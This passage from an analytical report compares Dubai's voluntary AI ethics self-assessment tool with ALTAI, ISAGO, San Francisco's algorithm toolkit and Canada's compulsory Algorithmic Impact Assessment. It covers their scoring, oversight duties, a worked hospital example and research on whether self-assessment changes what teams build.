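| Dubai's tool | No, unless an organisation makes it so | A percentage and performance alerts | No | None | Apparently still online in late 2025 |
| Canada's assessment | Yes, for federal departments | An impact level from I to IV, with duties | Yes | Expert review from Level II upwards | In use, with a page dated May 2026 |
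| ALTAI | No | A self-evaluation on seven requirements | No | None | Web version online in June |
| ISAGO | No | A self-assessment of AI governance | No | None | Singapore has since added newer frameworks |
| San Francisco toolkit | No | A risk score and suggested safeguards | No | None, though a review board is one suggestion | Website online in August |

### The voluntary tools

ALTAI is the closest to Dubai's tool. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence presented the final version on 17 July 2020, after a pilot with more than 350 participants, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group's own document, lists seven requirements against which organisations evaluate their systems: human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency,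 fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. A hospital using ALTAI would therefore face questions about how it protects patient records, whereas Dubai's tool doesn't score privacy.

Organisations can pick the parts of ALTAI that suit their system, according to DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*. Teams can therefore skip irrelevant questions, which seem to lower a score in Dubai's tool, but they can also skip parts on which they would do badly. The European Commission offers ALTAI as a PDF and as a web tool.

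Singapore's media regulator (IMDA) and its data protection commission (PDPC) developed ISAGO with the World Economic Forum. Their *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* explains that ISAGO accompanies a voluntary governance framework. ISAGO deals more with how an organisation manages AI than with the merits of any one system. In January 2026, Singapore also announced a framework for AI agents, according to an update to Werner's *Singapore Releases Advisory Guidelines on Personal Data Protection* (2024). Werner mentions several earlier initiatives that the new framework builds on. ISAGO isn't among them, though the list may not be complete.

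Officials using the San Francisco toolkit answer questions about an algorithm in seven categories and get a risk score. Route Fifty's *Making Algorithms Less Biased* (2018) gives the example of an algorithm that could be at high risk of historical bias because it uses an old dataset that has survived several changes in an organisation and its culture. An algorithm that makes decisions automatically is riskier than one that only presents information. The risk is also higher if officials can't inspect the code, because they may need to audit it.

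The toolkit also contains ways to reduce each risk, such as monitoring the algorithm's performance or setting up a review board. Sometimes the best response is to drop the project. "You may want to consider not doing it," said Andrew Nicklin of the Center for Government Excellence (GovEx), the Johns Hopkins University centre that released the toolkit. New York City tried the toolkit on the automation behind its teacher evaluations, and other local governments tried it on algorithms that judge whether a child is at risk of abuse or neglect. These uses are far more sensitive than those of most systems DEWA assessed with Dubai's tool.

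It is hard to tell whether many cities used the toolkit after those trials. Its entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, *Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit*, still had no use cases in May 2026, although that may only mean that nobody had submitted one. The toolkit's website apparently still worked in August, when Institut du Numérique Responsable's *Ethics & algorithms toolkit* recorded a check of the link.

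San Francisco has since made disclosure compulsory. In a 2024 ordinance, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors noted that the city's technology department "did not generally know which AI products and systems were in use". The ordinance created a public inventory, for which departments and vendors must answer 22 standard questions about each technology, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*. The inventory excludes AI that departments use only for internal administration or cybersecurity. Unlike Dubai's tool, it lets the public know that a system exists, although it doesn't show whether the system is fair.

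### How Canada scores harm

Canadian federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated decision system. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that assists or replaces human judgement in an administrative decision about a client. This includes simple rule-based systems, which the UAE's federal definition of AI leaves out. But the directive doesn't apply to private firms, which Smart Dubai had hoped to reach.

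The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Of these, 107 come from the questions about the system's impact on people and about its data. The mitigation answers are worth at most 77 points. The calculation is then:

- If mitigation is below 80% of its maximum, current score = raw impact score.
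- If mitigation is 80% or more, current score = 0.85 × raw impact score.

The impact level depends on the current score as a percentage of 169. Level I is up to 25%, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75%, and Level IV is 76% up.

Mitigation has a limited effect under this formula. A department needs 62 of the 77 mitigation points to get any reduction, and the reduction can lower a system by at most one level. A system with a raw score above about 90% stays at Level IV however well the department manages the risks.

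The directive sets different duties for each level. In the April 2023 text, Level I systems need no expert review and can make decisions without direct human involvement. At Level II, the department must publish either the findings of a review by at least one qualified expert or the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At Level III, a human must also make the final decision, and the deputy head of the department must approve the system. At Level IV, the department needs at least two experts and the approval of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issues the directive.

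The review is a real check, but the reviewers aren't wholly independent. Departments select them, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and at Level II the expert can come from another government body.

Departments must also publish their final answers. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 for a system that helps officials manage a workload of claims. On the current scale, 30 points is about 18% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level I. Its mitigation score is about 38% of the maximum, which is too low to reduce the raw score. Anyone can look this up and ask the department why it didn't do more, but nobody can do the same for DEWA's 13 systems.

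Under Canada's scoring rules, departments that don't know the answer to a question should choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious on mitigation questions, but on risk questions it makes the system look safer, so a department that has investigated its system's risks could end up with a higher impact level than one that hasn't. In Dubai, a team that doesn't know whether it meets a guideline would have no basis for claiming points.

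### An emergency room under both systems

The AI Lab's system for detecting deterioration in emergency-room patients illustrates how much the two approaches differ. The scores in this example are invented, and Canada's directive probably wouldn't cover a hospital's clinical software.

Suppose a careful team and a careless team build the same system. The careful team meets nearly every guideline in full and scores 95% on Dubai's tool. The careless team rates itself "partial" on half the guidelines and "none" on the rest, and scores 35%. Smart Dubai would advise the careless team to do more work before going ahead, but neither team would be required to act on its score.

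In Canada, the two teams would have similar risk scores, because a missed deterioration could kill a patient in either case. Say the raw score is 110 out of 169, or 65%. The careful team gets 65 mitigation points, which lowers its current score to 93.5, or 55%. The careless team gets 30 points and stays at 65%. Both systems are at Level III, so both teams need an expert review, approval from the head of the department, and a human to make the final decision.

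Canada's method seems better for deciding how much scrutiny a system needs, because even a careful team can be wrong, and in an emergency room its mistakes could be fatal. Dubai's percentage is more useful for showing a team how much work it has left, which Canada's impact level hardly reflects. The danger is treating a high percentage as evidence that a system is low-risk.

Dubai's decision type is a rough measure of harm, so the contrast is only partial. But even if the team classified the emergency-room system as critical, it could proceed without the external audit. A Canadian department must complete its expert review before using the system, and the Treasury Board can impose consequences if it doesn't.

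The incentives to answer dishonestly also differ, because a team in Dubai gains by exaggerating its safeguards and a Canadian department gains by understating harm. Publishing the answers makes understating harm riskier, since a patients' group could read them and object. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023), which studies impact assessments in fields such as privacy and the environment, also treats the ability to contest harms as essential. It warns governments against "defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics".

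### Was Dubai's tool the first?

At the launch in January 2019, Smart Dubai called its questionnaire the "world's first city-government endorsed AI Ethics Self-Assessment Tool". GovEx had already released the San Francisco toolkit in September 2018. The toolkit's introduction, reproduced in beSpacific's *Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit*, lists the City and County of San Francisco as one of the four organisations that worked on it. DataSF, the city's data office, was a partner, and the city's former chief data officer publicly promoted the toolkit.

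Smart Dubai could defend the claim by reading it narrowly. A university centre led the American project, and San Francisco may never have formally endorsed the toolkit. The toolkit is also a set of PDF worksheets for assessing and managing algorithmic risk, according to OECD OPSI's *Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit* (2018), while Dubai's tool is an online questionnaire that scores AI systems against the city's own ethics guidelines. Dubai may well have been the first city to publish such a questionnaire.

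But San Francisco had already helped develop a tool for officials to assess the ethical risks of their own algorithms, so the claim is wrong if it means, as an ordinary reader would assume, that no city had backed anything similar before. The American group also thought it was first, and Techwire's *Toolkit Targets Bias in Government Algorithms* reported that nothing else like the toolkit existed.

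### How researchers classify it

In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) list Dubai's tool as one of 16 "algorithmic assessment" tools, alongside Canada's, San Francisco's and ALTAI. They inspected more than 350 reports and websites and selected 100 that were reliable, recent and geographically diverse. From these they extracted 121 ways of putting AI principles into practice, including laws, standards, software and training courses.

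This shows only that researchers had noticed the tool. Tidjon and Khomh don't test the 16 tools or compare their results, and their category groups Canada's compulsory assessment with voluntary questionnaires. Another entry, which they attribute to the University of Colorado's law school, has the same name as Dubai's tool, so the list may contain a mistake. They conclude more broadly that organisations still lack effective tools and practical training for applying AI principles.

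In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) distinguish "top-down" auditing frameworks, which come from national or regional strategies, from "bottom-up" ones, which grow out of the work of data protection regulators. They class Smart Dubai's 2019 document as top-down, like the Australian government's. The article is conceptual and uses existing frameworks as examples.

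The label "auditing framework" overstates what Dubai's tool does. Mökander and colleagues themselves say that auditing requires an auditor who is independent of the people under audit, and Dubai's tool has no auditor. The guidelines could serve as the standard for an audit, but filling in the questionnaire is not an audit. This weakness is common among AI ethics tools. *Putting AI Ethics to Work*, a review that compares them with older methods from finance, engineering and other fields, also finds gaps in auditing and risk assessment.

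### Does self-assessment change what teams build?

The best way to measure a self-assessment's effect would be to have outsiders test and compare systems that teams built with and without one. The closest studies measure other things, such as what people learn from a toolkit.

For *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (2024), Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues ran four online workshops, each two and a half hours long, with 17 early-career AI researchers, nearly all of them students. The participants matched human values to the advice in one toolkit, then brainstormed with that toolkit and another. Examples and open-ended questions helped them understand ethical values and consider how to build them into AI systems. This gives some support to Smart Dubai's decision to list example measures under each guideline. But brainstorming in a workshop is very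 different from changing a real product under a deadline, and the researchers didn't follow the participants back to their work.

At one stage in their search for toolkits to study, they had 21 candidates for technical users, and they dropped 15 because they found no evidence of recent use. They judged this from search rankings, practitioners' lists and signs of an active community, so they could have missed toolkits that organisations use privately.

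More recent research examines when voluntary ethics codes work. In *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape*, Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret (2025) compared the UAE with Kuwait, using 62 public documents, 39 interviews with officials and a case study of Smart Dubai. They conclude that efficiency targets serve wider social goals only when backed by enforceable safeguards. They also warn of "ethics-washing", in which governments use non-binding principles instead of law or independent oversight. They base that warning on international research, so it gives reason to be suspicious of voluntary tools but is not evidence of what Dubai's tool did.

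They report that the Smart Dubai programme obliges government bodies to join a central data system and has a single office to monitor compliance. So Dubai could impose rules on its own departments, and it did so for data sharing. It could also have required them to complete the questionnaire, as the RTA did for its own projects, without setting any rules for the AI systems themselves.

The main objection to self-rating is that people who want to launch a system will tend to judge it kindly. Mökander and colleagues want auditors to work outside the normal chain of command, both to prevent collusion and to make clear who is responsible when a system causes harm. They also describe "ethics bluewashing", in which an organisation makes unsupported claims to look more ethical than it is. An organisation could easily use an unchecked percentage score in this way.

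Defenders of light, voluntary tools reply that people use them, and early enough to learn something. San Francisco's former chief data officer praised the city's toolkit as something officials could use immediately, "without complicated policy or overhead". Canada's early experience lends this argument some support. Soon after the directive took effect, departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself, according to a newspaper report cited in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. Dubai reported 18 assessments in its first 13 months. Governments also still see value in the approach. The UK launched a new self-assessment tool for data and AI ethics in December 2025, according to Data in Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025).

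The reply defends the questionnaire well, but it is a weak reason to leave the answers unchecked. Canadian departments should also complete their assessment early, at the beginning of the design phase, and then again before the system goes into use. Dubai could have kept its light tool for the first stage and asked someone outside the team to review the answers at the second. Even a review by a separate unit within the same organisation would have helped, and it would have cost much less than an external audit. Mökander and colleagues accept that arrangement as long as the unit is independent of the people who run the project.
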